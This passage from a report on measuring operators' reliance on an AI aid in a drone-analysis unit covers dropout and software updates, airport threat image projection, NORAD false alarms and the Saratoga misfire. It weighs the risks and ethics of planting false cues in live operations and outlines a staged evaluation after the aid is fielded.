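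Attitudes to an AI seem to improve with exposure, almost regardless of its design. *Tailored to you* (2026), which took daily measures from chatbot users, found that sustained exposure did more than personalisation to make an AI seem competent and useful. If a force introduced a new interface and saw operators' trust rise over the next month, it could easily credit the interface with a change that would have happened anyway. To check, it would need to compare those operators with a group using the old interface over the same month.

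Exposure may also change the judgements people make before they see the AI's advice. In *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies), participants made credit estimates over three sessions, and their first estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy also improved, so they were probably learning something useful, but this drift in first estimates can make RSR misleading.

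Reliance can also begin too low. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an AI tool that warned clinicians at Penda, a group of primary-care clinics, about possible mistakes. In the first month, clinicians often ignored its red alerts. They left alerts unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues whose AI ran in the background without showing them its output. Penda reviewed the alerts, judged them generally good and coached the clinicians. The rate of ignored alerts then fell substantially.

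A one-month trial would have shown that the alerts barely changed what clinicians did. The improvement came at least partly from coaching, so it reflects how Penda managed the clinicians as well as how they adapted to the tool. The falling rate doesn't show whether clinicians also became more willing to follow a bad alert. A military unit could copy the comparison with a silently running aid to measure how often operators would agree with the aid without seeing its output.

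The longest record of real use covers five years of radiologists working with an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that they still disagreed with the AI after years of use, so long experience does not always lead to automatic acceptance. They accepted its negative results more readily than its positive ones. Later scans supported their decisions more often when they diagnosed a clot that the AI had missed than when they rejected one that it had reported.

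The radiologists' use of the AI changed over five years, but the data did not show whether the change was good, because it was consistent with either learning or automation bias. Drone analysts would be harder to assess because they rarely see the same truck again, whereas patients often return for another scan that can be used to check the first reading.

### The effect of a recent error

A measurement taken just after an error may differ from one taken a few days later. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing coding agents, found that users were better at catching silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank once a correct interaction came in between. Manzey's students, by contrast, kept checking carefully through two hours of correct diagnoses. The coding tasks had fewer safeguards against haste, since participants checked less when time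 was short or the code was long. Those conditions may be closer to those in a busy unit.

If the extra care that operators take after noticing an error fades within a few cues, it will hardly show in weekly averages. If it lasts for weeks, each error an operator notices will temporarily shift her measured reliance, and researchers who fit a straight line will mistake the shift for noise or, when it comes near the start or end of the study, for part of the slope. The log should therefore record when each operator learned of an error, so that researchers can include the time since then in the statistical model.

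### People who leave

Volunteers drop out of long studies quickly. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) asked 28 physicians to keep a diary about an AI assistant for five days, and only ten completed all five. Their ratings showed no significant trend, but ten people are too few to rule one out. Mitchell and colleagues note that scheduled participation drives people away and that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging them. A force that logs ordinary work avoids the scheduling problem, but it may still want to discount the first weeks of data if analysts work more carefully at first because they are being logged.

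Rotation will be the study's main source of dropout. A growth model can still use data from people who leave early. But with the same noise and slope spread as before, an analyst who leaves after six of 12 weekly measurements provides only about a quarter as much information about the average slope as one who stays. Planners who expect many mid-study postings should recruit extra people at the start or time the study to fit the posting cycle.

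Rotation distorts the measured trend more when operators' reliance is related to whether they leave. Suppose 60 analysts start by checking 80 per cent of the AI's outputs. Over 12 weeks, 30 of them hold that rate and the other 30 fall to 40 per cent, so the average falls by 20 points. If 20 of the second group have transferred out by then, perhaps because the work bores them, the average among those who remain is 70 per cent, and the measured fall is only 10 points. A growth model can correct much of this error by using the leavers' earlier records, if those records show the decline. It can't correct for declines that began after a leaver's last measurement.

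Selective dropout also makes the remaining people look more alike than the original group, and Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues warn that this leads researchers to underestimate how much slopes vary. A study planned from such data would be too small. If the true spread of slopes is 2 points a week rather than 1, the 12-week study needs 74 operators per group rather than 27.

### Missions and software that change

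A change of mission can be mistaken for a gradual change in analysts' habits. Suppose the drone unit moves from forest to desert halfway through a 12-week study, and the share of cues its analysts check drops by 10 percentage points because the footage is easier. A straight line fitted to the data will show a steady fall of about 1.3 points a week, even though checking was level before and after the move. Researchers can avoid this error by recording when each crew moved and comparing similar cues, such as daytime cues on open roads in both places. If every crew moved in the same week, researchers can't rule out that something else changed then.

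Software updates make changes in reliance harder to interpret because they alter what the operator ought to do. An analyst who checks less after an update may be responding sensibly to a better aid. In *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr's group interviewed logistics experts, some of whom had used an AI planning system since its introduction several years earlier. They said that inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted the growth of their trust and made the system harder to understand and control. These were recollections rather than repeated measurements, so they can't show how large each disruption was or how long it lasted.

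The same experts sometimes overrode correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. A rise in overrides after an update could likewise mean that the new version doesn't account for something operators care about, even if its answers are technically right.

A study that treats each update as the start of a new trajectory loses much of the benefit of a long follow-up. If a new version arrives every four weeks, three versions give 12 weekly measurements, but the squared deviations of measurement times from each version's mean time add up to only 15, compared with 143 for 12 weeks on a single version. Even if each operator's slope is the same for all three versions, the study needs 121 operators per group instead of 27. A force that wants to measure reliance should therefore keep some crews on one version for several months, if it can do so safely, or at least give the update to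 different crews in different weeks.

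## Planted test items in airport screening and radar watches

It is hard to measure how often the drone analysts catch wrong cues, because such cues are rare and it takes time to find out which ones were wrong. Airports have a similar problem because weapons rarely turn up in hand luggage, so many test their screeners with planted images of weapons. Each planted image is a *probe*, a planned measurement during use.

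### How threat image projection works

In airport screening, the technique is called *threat image projection*. The X-ray machine stores images of guns, knives, bombs and other banned items. When a passenger's bag goes through, the software sometimes merges one of these images into the bag's X-ray at a random position, so the screener sees, for example, a pistol beside a pair of shoes.

If a screener suspects a banned item, she presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the item was a test image. If it was, she examines the same bag again without the image, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener who doesn't respond to a test image in time gets a message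 that she missed it.

Airports typically plant images in 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose *hit rate*, the share of planted images they detect, falls below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their hit rates.

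### Four years at one airport

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019. The machines planted an image in 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images every six months and knew that the airport was using them to monitor their work.

The researchers wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. They used *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than from chance. They estimated it by repeatedly splitting each screener's results into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed across screeners. About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication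 or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

They also tested whether the scores reflect how well people find real weapons. The airport regularly ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to smuggle real banned items past the screeners, who caught 79 per cent of them. If a screener's hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher, her odds of passing a covert test were 46 per cent higher. That would raise a 79 per cent chance of passing to about 85 per cent. (The paper's text puts the increase in the odds at 48 per cent, but the coefficient in its table works out at 46.)

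The paper gives two totals for the covert tests, 1,194 tests of 474 screeners and 1,184 tests of 468. The second is probably the one analysed, since only it matches the reported average of 2.53 tests per screener. The difference of ten tests hardly affects the result. The counts by type of item add up to 1,483, which matches neither total.

The scores were based on an average of 1,072 images per screener, so a score based on 100 images would be a weaker guide to performance on covert tests. The scores also included images from up to six months after each covert test, by which time staff had discussed the result with the screener. The study therefore shows that the scores correlate with covert test results, which is a slightly weaker finding than showing that one can forecast the other.

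### Judging a person by one miss

The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The formula closely matched the airport's data. The table applies it to the result of 0.7 for 100 images.

| Planted images per person | *k* | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
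| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 171 | 1.71 | 0.80 |
| 386 | 3.86 | 0.90 |

With a single image, about 98 per cent of the variation between people's results is chance. Suppose screeners detect 88 per cent of planted images on average. A supervisor who knows nothing about a new screener should estimate her hit rate at 88 per cent. If she then misses one image, the estimate should fall by 0.023 × 88, or about 2 points, to 86 per cent. If she instead detects 70 out of 100 images, it should fall to about 75 per cent.

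An analyst's response to a first failure is likewise a single result. If first failures distinguish people about as well as planted weapons do, missing one should barely change a commander's opinion of an analyst. First failures might distinguish people better, but researchers can't find out from one result per analyst.

Measuring change in one person takes even more images. With a hit rate of around 88 per cent and 100 images in each of two periods, the rate has to change by about 9 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An analyst who handles 50 cues a day would need 69 working days to get 100 planted items at the airport's rate, so the two periods would take about seven months.

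### Less favourable results

An earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger found that planted images in cabin baggage were a poor measure of individual screeners. They compared 333 screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. The correlation was 0.19 for one month of data and 0.33 for seven months. Each hit rate used only half the data, and correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises the seven-month correlation to about 0.5, which is still too low for judging individuals. Correlations between successive months ranged from 0.32 to 0.58.

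The same method worked much better for 74 screeners of hold baggage, with correlations of 0.70 for one month and 0.94 for 16 months. Their images were harder, so their scores differed more than those of the cabin screeners, who detected nearly everything. The hold-baggage system also showed complete, prepared images of bags, whereas the cabin system inserted weapons into the image of whichever bag was being screened, which made some weapons much harder to find than others.

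Complete images also let an airport plant harmless bags as well as dangerous ones. A screener who raises the alarm at every bag will have a perfect hit rate, and only harmless bags can reveal that she is doing this. Cabin screeners raised the alarm on between 0 and 19 per cent of bags with no test image, so some of the differences in their hit rates may reflect caution rather than skill. Airports can show invented bags to hold-baggage screeners because they usually work out of sight of the passengers. A drone analyst is also far from what she is looking at, so testers could give her complete clips, including empty ones.

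Buser and colleagues found the same ceiling in their own data. As the average hit rate increased over the four years, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first six months to 189 in the last six. In that final period, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

Screeners may have become more skilled or may have learned the images. The airport used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing some 250 items from four angles. If it had replaced none of them, a typical screener who stayed for four years would have seen each item five or six times. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of the images a year, which still leaves many repeats. This is a serious problem for tracking reliance over months, because analysts who come to recognise the planted clips could keep a high score while paying less attention to real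 ones.

Evidence that planted images predict the detection of real weapons is also mixed. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and colleagues (2017) found a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in a second data set. But the missing correlation is weak evidence against a link if each screener took only a few covert tests. If a covert test is as noisy as a planted image, then with 2.5 tests per person, even a perfect measure of skill would correlate at only about 0.24 with the results.

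Some planted images also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 images from their airport, and 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, which is not a realistic hiding place. The share was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons.

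The flaws seem to have helped screeners only a little. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same 600 images in a simulator. Weapons that lined up badly with the rest of the luggage were easier to find, but weapons that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers calculated that without the badly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners missed 21 per cent of covert tests, so a high score on planted images doesn't show what share of real weapons a screener would find.

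### Artificial signals on a sonar watch

The idea of planting test items predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. Radar operators had to watch for signals that seldom came. People are poorly suited to this task, particularly after disrupted sleep, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about armoured vehicle crews.

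Naval researchers later tried this with sonar, where operators also wait for faint, infrequent signals and usually don't learn how well they are doing. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) describes four experiments that added artificial signals to a simulated watch and gave people feedback on their performance. In all four, people detected targets markedly faster, and the benefit generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced system, confirmed these results.

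People became willing to report a target on weaker evidence, and false alarms rose modestly, though people quickly recognised and reported most of them. They also detected targets better and spent more time looking at the search display. Mackie and colleagues showed that the extra signals alone could not explain the improvement, so the feedback may have contributed a good deal.

*Training for vigilance* (Szalma, Hancock and colleagues, 2006) describes a 1985 experiment in which people watched a line on a screen for small increases in length and heard a tone as feedback. Feedback on correct detections and false alarms made people better at telling signals from non-signals and reduced the usual decline over time. Feedback on misses did neither, perhaps because it didn't tell them what they should have noticed. If that holds for airports, telling a screener that she missed a weapon may help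 her less than confirming that she found one.

### More targets and more attention

Planted signals make operators look at the display more, which is good for a navy. But it also means that results from watches with planted signals may overstate how well operators detect signals on an ordinary watch.

In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Cormier and Fobes (1996) planned to test whether planted images could improve and maintain screeners' performance as well as monitor it. They also planned to try showing fewer planted images and repeating the same ones, which would help separate the measurement from its side effects.

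People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, because they become less inclined to report one. Planted images counteract this by making targets more common. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees at work is a test. Her hit rate therefore describes her performance when about one bag in 34 contains a planted item. It would probably be lower if the airport stopped planting them.

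The effect on the drone unit could be much larger. Suppose testers used *false cues*, probes in which they deliberately make the aid wrong, for 2.9 per cent of its output. Together with the aid's natural errors, about 3 per cent of cues would be wrong instead of 0.1 per cent. At 20 seconds per check, an analyst who checked everything would spend about 11 minutes for each error she caught, instead of five and a half hours. It would make sense for her to check far more often, and the testers would be measuring how people work with an aid that is wrong 30 times as often as the real one.

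Planting one false cue in 1,000 would only double the error rate, but each analyst would then need 2,000 working days to receive 100 planted cues. All 60 analysts together would receive about 60 a month. If they caught around 88 per cent, a month's results would be enough to estimate the unit's catch rate to within about 8 percentage points. Planting cues at a low rate can therefore measure a unit's performance while disturbing its habits less, but it can't be used to rank individuals.

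Buser and colleagues also warn that if screeners encounter weapons only as test images, they may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test image. They therefore think airports should keep running covert tests with real items, which make screeners expect real threats. An analyst might make a similar mistake by challenging a cue, learning that it isn't a test and concluding that it must be right.

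### Resisting a wrong cue

Most planted images in airports test whether a screener can find a weapon, but not whether she can resist wrong advice, which the drone unit also needs to know about its operators.

In the earlier example, the analysts Ines and Tom both accept 95 per cent of cues, but Ines checks whenever she disagrees with the aid and Tom never checks. If testers planted launchers that the aid marked correctly, Ines would accept about 99 per cent of the marks and Tom about 96 per cent, even though Tom accepts 36 of the 50 wrong cues and Ines accepts 12. Planting launchers that the aid left unmarked would be more informative, because it would show whether analysts still search for themselves, but neither test would show whether they can reject a false mark.

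Some airport screeners work with explosives-detection software that can mislead them. The software draws a red frame around anything that might be a bomb, and in some countries the screener then decides whether the alarm is right. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation of this task with 112 professional screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. The software correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs. For some screeners, it also drew frames around harmless areas of bags that had a gun or a knife elsewhere. Screeners missed more knives when the software misplaced frames in this way, although the researchers had told them that such errors could happen.

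A drone analyst could make the same kind of mistake. If the aid marks a fuel lorry as a launcher, she might examine it, correctly reject the mark and move on without noticing a real launcher under the trees at the edge of the picture. Her log would show a careful check and a correct override. Testers could detect the error only if they knew about both vehicles.

Huegli and colleagues suggest giving screeners clear instructions or sending every bag with an alarm straight to a second inspection. Their experiment took place in a training facility, where 24 per cent of the images contained a banned item, so people may miss knives at a different rate at a real checkpoint. An airport could measure that rate by planting misplaced frames during normal work. This would lead to some unnecessary bag searches, but a wrong cue in a live military operation could do far more harm.

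## Whether false cues can be planted in live military operations

Testers who make the drone aid mark a fuel lorry as a launcher during a live operation may get the driver killed if the analyst believes it. Whether a unit should ever take that risk depends on the kind of probe and on where the analyst's answer is sent.

### Four kinds of probe

| Probe | Example in the drone unit | What it measures | What could go wrong |
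|---|---|---|---|
| Planted target | Software draws a launcher into a live clip | Whether analysts find launchers | Someone sends a patrol, or fires, at a place with no launcher |
| Wrong cue | The aid marks a real fuel lorry as a launcher | Whether analysts reject bad advice | Someone attacks the lorry |
| Withheld cue | The aid finds a real launcher and the software hides the mark | Whether analysts still search for themselves | The launcher escapes, or fires |
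| Replay | Analysts work through old clips at a separate station | Whether analysts can catch errors when they try | The old clips get into the live system |

A planted target and a wrong cue can both send people to the wrong place, but the wrong cue is more dangerous because it points at a real vehicle with people in it. It is also the test the unit needs most, since planted targets can't show whether analysts reject the aid's mistakes.

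Withheld cues are the hardest to justify, because testers have to be fairly sure that a launcher is real and then hide it from their own side. A withheld cue does serious harm if the analyst misses the launcher, whereas a planted target or a wrong cue does so only if it fools her and somebody acts on her mistake.

Replay is the safest method, and once testers have established what a clip shows, they can use it to stage any kind of error. But an analyst at a separate station knows she is being tested.

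### The case for planting

An AI's natural errors are rare and often go unnoticed, but when testers plant a false cue, they know the right answer before the analyst responds. Planting cues in live operations also lets them see how the analyst works when tired and busy. Airports have inserted test images into X-ray scans of real bags for decades.

Planting false cues might also add very little to the risk the unit already runs. Suppose the 60 analysts together get 60 planted false cues and 60 natural ones a month, and accept half of each. Over a year, 360 natural errors get past them. They also accept 360 planted cues, but the software reveals each one as soon as the analyst responds. If the reveal fails once in 1,000 times, about one planted cue gets through every three years, compared with about 1,000 natural errors. If the results helped the force prevent even 1 per cent of those natural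 errors, it would avoid ten errors for each one that planting caused.

That argument is hard to dismiss, because refusing to plant cues leaves the natural errors in place. Its weak point is the assumption that reveals fail one at a time. Until somebody noticed it, a software fault would let through every false cue that the analysts accepted, about 1.5 a day. A day of this would do as much damage as four years of isolated failures. The figure of one in 1,000 is also invented, and by the rule of three, testers would need 3,000 reveals without a failure to support it.

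### Test data on the warning screens

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario appeared as a mass attack on the missile-warning display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, forwarded a detailed account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter.

According to Brown, the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars had detected none and satellites that were working normally had detected no launches. The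 officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

The alarm sent up ten fighters and the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of American nuclear forces. The best-known version of the story, in which Odom woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at three that morning, may combine two incidents. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an early-morning call to Odom on 3 October about a different false alarm.

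Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers when the test data crossed into the live display, and nobody established exactly how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

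Brown told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real on two successive days, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March, a radar's computer misclassified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator in Australia sent out test data as real by putting a switch in the wrong position.

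The slip on 6 March did no harm because people realised at once what had happened. The testers had notified everyone involved 72 hours ahead, switched on lights that signalled a test and opened a shared voice line. Testers who plant a secret cue give up this protection, because a leaked cue reaches people who don't know a test is under way.

NORAD's lasting remedy was to stop testing software on the live system. It built a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

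Opinions differ on how worrying these incidents were. Brown found "considerable reassurance" in how well the people and the independent sensors had coped. GAO later testified that false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks such an alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

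A false cue about one lorry would alarm far fewer people than a false warning of a mass missile attack, but it would be harder to disprove. A drone unit may have only one camera over the road, whereas the officers in 1979 had several independent sensors to consult.

### Drills and simulated tracks

Armed forces already put simulated threats into operational equipment, and call this *embedded training* when they do it to train the equipment's users. *Integrated BMD Ground Test Completed, Missile Defense Agency Reports* (Via Satellite, 2006) describes an American missile-defence test in which testers injected simulated attacks into sensors and weapon systems at several sites at once, and the systems responded over their normal communication links. The Missile Defense Agency says ground tests can cover threats and environments that would cost too much to recreate in flight tests. But planned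 tests of a whole defence system are very different from secretly checking whether an operator is still paying attention.

The Department of Defense's testing manual encourages a similar approach to AI. Under the manual, testers should combine the live system with simulation so that they can explore its failures safely, and their plans must clearly define which data are real and which are synthetic. The manual does not mention planting false cues in real operations.

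On 11 September 2001, an American air-defence sector was running a major exercise, and its staff were at first unsure whether the hijackings were part of it. At about 9.30 that morning, while staff were searching for a hijacked aircraft, the exercise's simulated radar feed appeared on their screens. The officer in charge ordered them to turn it off, and they did within ten seconds, according to oredigger61's *9-11*, a draft blog post based on recordings from the operations floor. Its author concludes that the exercise did not interfere with the response.

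The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a drill aboard the American aircraft carrier Saratoga that ended much worse. During a NATO exercise in October 1992, an officer ordered a short-notice simulated missile attack on nearby ships that were playing the enemy. A supervisor woke the missile crew shortly before midnight, and nobody briefed them. One of them asked, "Is this the real thing?" The operator relaying the orders, who hadn't been briefed either, said yes. The crew fired two missiles into a Turkish ship, killing five people and seriously injuring 13.

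The officers giving the orders knew it was a drill, but they gave permission to "arm and tune" the missiles without realising that the crew had learned to use those words only for real firing. A safety officer who knows about a test therefore offers little protection unless he also understands what everyone else is about to do.

The Navy's court of inquiry recommended separate checklists for firing and training, with standard terms to distinguish the two. This remedy wouldn't work for secret probes, because distinct terms would reveal them.

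### Real events that look like tests

A false cue can distract staff from a real event even if they never pass it on. Hart and Goldwater (1980) raised this problem in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after a faulty computer component caused more false warnings in June 1980. Command post staff recognised within minutes that the data were wrong, but the two senators noted an air of confusion afterwards and asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data.

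Repeated tests may also teach people to dismiss real errors as tests. If testers plant one error for each natural one, an analyst who assumes that a wrong cue is a test will be right half the time, so she may not report the aid's real failures. Revealing each test immediately should mostly prevent this, because any error not revealed as a test must be real. But analysts may get into the habit of waiting a few seconds to see whether a message reveals a test, and that delay could matter in a real attack.

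Frequent false alarms don't always make people careless. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, or about one every five days. None was an attack, yet the operators still took the November display seriously. But Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained at the time of complacency in handling false alerts.

### What a false cue would measure

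When an analyst falls for a false cue and is then told it was planted, she learns that she is being tested, and she will probably tell her crew. Unless she had already noticed a natural failure, the planted cue also becomes the first AI failure she notices, which can happen only once.

If testers plant three false cues at random each working day, about 13 of the unit's 60 analysts will have received at least one by the end of the first week, but about nine of its 12 crews will have. If crewmates tell each other about the tests, testers can get at most 12 results from people who didn't know about them, one per crew, which is too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate.

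From then on, false cues measure how well analysts watch for tests. A unit that accepts 40 per cent of false cues while expecting them probably accepts at least as many natural errors of the same kind. If the unit accepts few, the commander learns much less, because his analysts might be careful only while the tests continue.

A force could plant false cues permanently, as airports do with fake weapons. Watching for tests would then be part of the job, so the results would reflect how operators normally work. But the programme would also become a way of keeping operators alert, and the force ought to compare it with safer ways to do so, such as having the aid flag footage that is too poor to judge.

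### Consent and deception

Airport screeners know that their employer plants images, though not in which bags. An ethics board also approved Buser and colleagues' study of the results. A force could likewise tell analysts, when they join the unit, that some cues will be false. Telling them would remove most of the deception, but also most of the surprise that a study of first failures depends on.

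A soldier is less free to refuse than a volunteer in a laboratory, and she may fear that a bad result will hurt her chances of promotion. The Common Rule, the main set of American rules on research with people, lets an ethics board approve a study that hides information from participants. Generally, the risk to participants must be minimal, and it must not be feasible to do the study without the deception.

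A plan to plant false cues might meet those conditions and still be dangerous, because the rules mainly protect participants and the person most at risk is the driver of the lorry. If a commander plants cues only to manage his own unit, with no aim of producing general knowledge, the rules may not count this as research, and an ethics board might never see the plan.

People who receive a leaked cue have not agreed to take part. In the 1979 false alarm, they included staff at Canadian and British command centres. The alarm also frightened people outside the alliance, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

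### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Cost | If the network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use only stations with no path to weapon release | Leaves out the operators whose errors matter most | Works, unless people pass the cue on by voice |
| Reveal the cue automatically within seconds | Shows the analyst's response, but not whether a reviewer would have caught the error | Works only if the analyst's own computer does the revealing |
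| Tag the cue so that it can't travel onward | Every connected system has to recognise the tag | Fails if a system loses the tag |
| Have a safety officer who knows | Takes a trained person on every shift, who may give the test away | Works only if the officer is in the room |
| Plant nothing in high-threat periods | Gives no data on the periods that matter most | Works only if planting stops unless someone renews permission |
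| Set stop rules | May end the study before it has enough results | Works only if people in the room can stop it themselves |

Actions at almost all stations can lead to weapon release. The analyst behind the false report about the Chinese ship presumably had no weapon to fire, yet forces prepared to intercept the ship. Any station whose reports can start an operation can lead to weapon release, though more slowly than a station that controls a weapon directly.

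The June 1980 false alarms suggest that tags marking a cue as false are fragile too. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent other command posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component changed some of the zeros to twos, and American bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then switched to line-check messages that looked nothing like a warning. A false cue can't be changed in that way, because it has to look real to the analyst. Only a hidden tag would tell other systems that it was false.

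Engineers could reverse the rule so that every system rejects any cue without proof that it is real. A fault would then stop false cues from spreading, but it would also stop real ones, possibly in the middle of an attack.

A safer probe would need a continuing signal to keep running, rather than a signal to stop. The analyst's computer could draw the false mark on top of the picture and erase it if the connection to the safety officer were lost. The computer would discard her answer instead of sending it on, so nothing false would enter the aid's records or reach another unit's screens. However, such a probe would test only the analyst, not the colleagues who review her work, and discarding her answer wouldn't undo a warning she had already shouted across the room.

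Operators on site must be able to stop a test immediately. On 11 September 2001, the officer on the floor removed the simulated tracks within seconds, while NORAD's call to end all exercise inputs came some 40 minutes later. Banning tests during high-threat periods is not enough, because such a period can begin before anyone knows it, as it did that morning.

### Where to draw the line

Replaying old clips is defensible if the analysts know about the programme and the stations can't send anything onward. Planting targets or wrong cues is also defensible in work that can't lead to an operation, such as labelling archived footage. Testers should not plant wrong cues or withhold cues in live work that can lead to an attack, or in any warning system that several units or countries share. Testing a unit the size of the invented one would reveal too little about first failures to justify the risk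 of killing someone.

The hardest case is live intelligence work in which several people review a report before anyone acts on it. A planted target might be acceptable there if the analyst's own computer identified it as fake within seconds. A wrong cue about a real vehicle would need a much stronger justification, because a reviewer who received it by mistake would see a real vehicle in the footage and might not realize the cue was wrong.

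Someone who shares Brown's confidence in people's ability to catch false alarms could reasonably go further, particularly if natural errors are already killing people. Sagan's argument favors more caution, because he regards the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as accidents to be expected in complex systems, and planting software would add another way for such a system to fail. Neither man was writing about false cues, but their disagreement matters because the case for planting depends on how often the safeguards would fail together. Brown's assurance to Carter held for less than four months. Before planting anything in live operations, a force could at least run the software on a separate network, break the links on purpose and count how many false cues escape.

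## How a staged evaluation after fielding could be designed

A force could learn a good deal about its analysts' reliance on the drone aid, without planting anything in live operations, by releasing the aid in stages and deciding beforehand what would halt each one. Military testing offers few examples to copy. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), a study for the Pentagon's operational test office, found that academic work on testing AI pays little attention to the stages after the test of the model itself. Medicine has gone further. For example, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages, from tests on old data to surveillance after deployment, and calls for studies of automation bias once clinicians can see the AI's output.

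A programme for the unit's 12 crews might look like this, with months of 20 working days.

| Stage | Month | Question | What would stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 1 | How do analysts work, and how many launchers do they miss? | The log loses entries, or testers can't establish the truth for enough clips |
| Hidden aid | 2 | Does the aid work on this unit's live footage? | Eight or more wrong cues in a random 3,000 |
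| Three crews | 3 | Do analysts reject the aid's mistakes? | Too many misses in replay tests |
| All crews, in steps | 4–6 | Does reliance change with experience? | Checking falls and analysts miss more errors |
| Monitoring | 7 onwards | Has anything changed? | An alarm that a review confirms sends the aid back to hidden running |

### Before anyone sees a cue

In month 1, analysts work as they always have. Testers measure the analysts' performance and check whether the log works, which they need to know before anybody depends on the aid.

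In month 2 the aid runs on live footage, but the software hides its marks from the analysts. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants had a blocked kidney. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random infant with the condition above a random infant without it. When the researchers ran the model silently on new patients, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. They found that the mix of ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91. A new camera could make the drone aid less accurate in the same way.

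To apply the stopping rule, testers review a random 3,000 of the month's 60,000 cues, which takes about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. The sample has about a 1 per cent chance of containing eight or more errors if the aid errs once in 1,000 cues, and about a 90 per cent chance if it errs once in 250. Testers also need to review a sample of unmarked clips to find launchers that the aid missed.

*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out, about an AI in the British health service, that a silent trial removes the risk of automation bias. A silent trial therefore can't measure reliance, but it does provide a baseline. The log records which clips the aid marked and whether the analyst opened the full footage for them, so testers can calculate her checking rate before she sees any marks.

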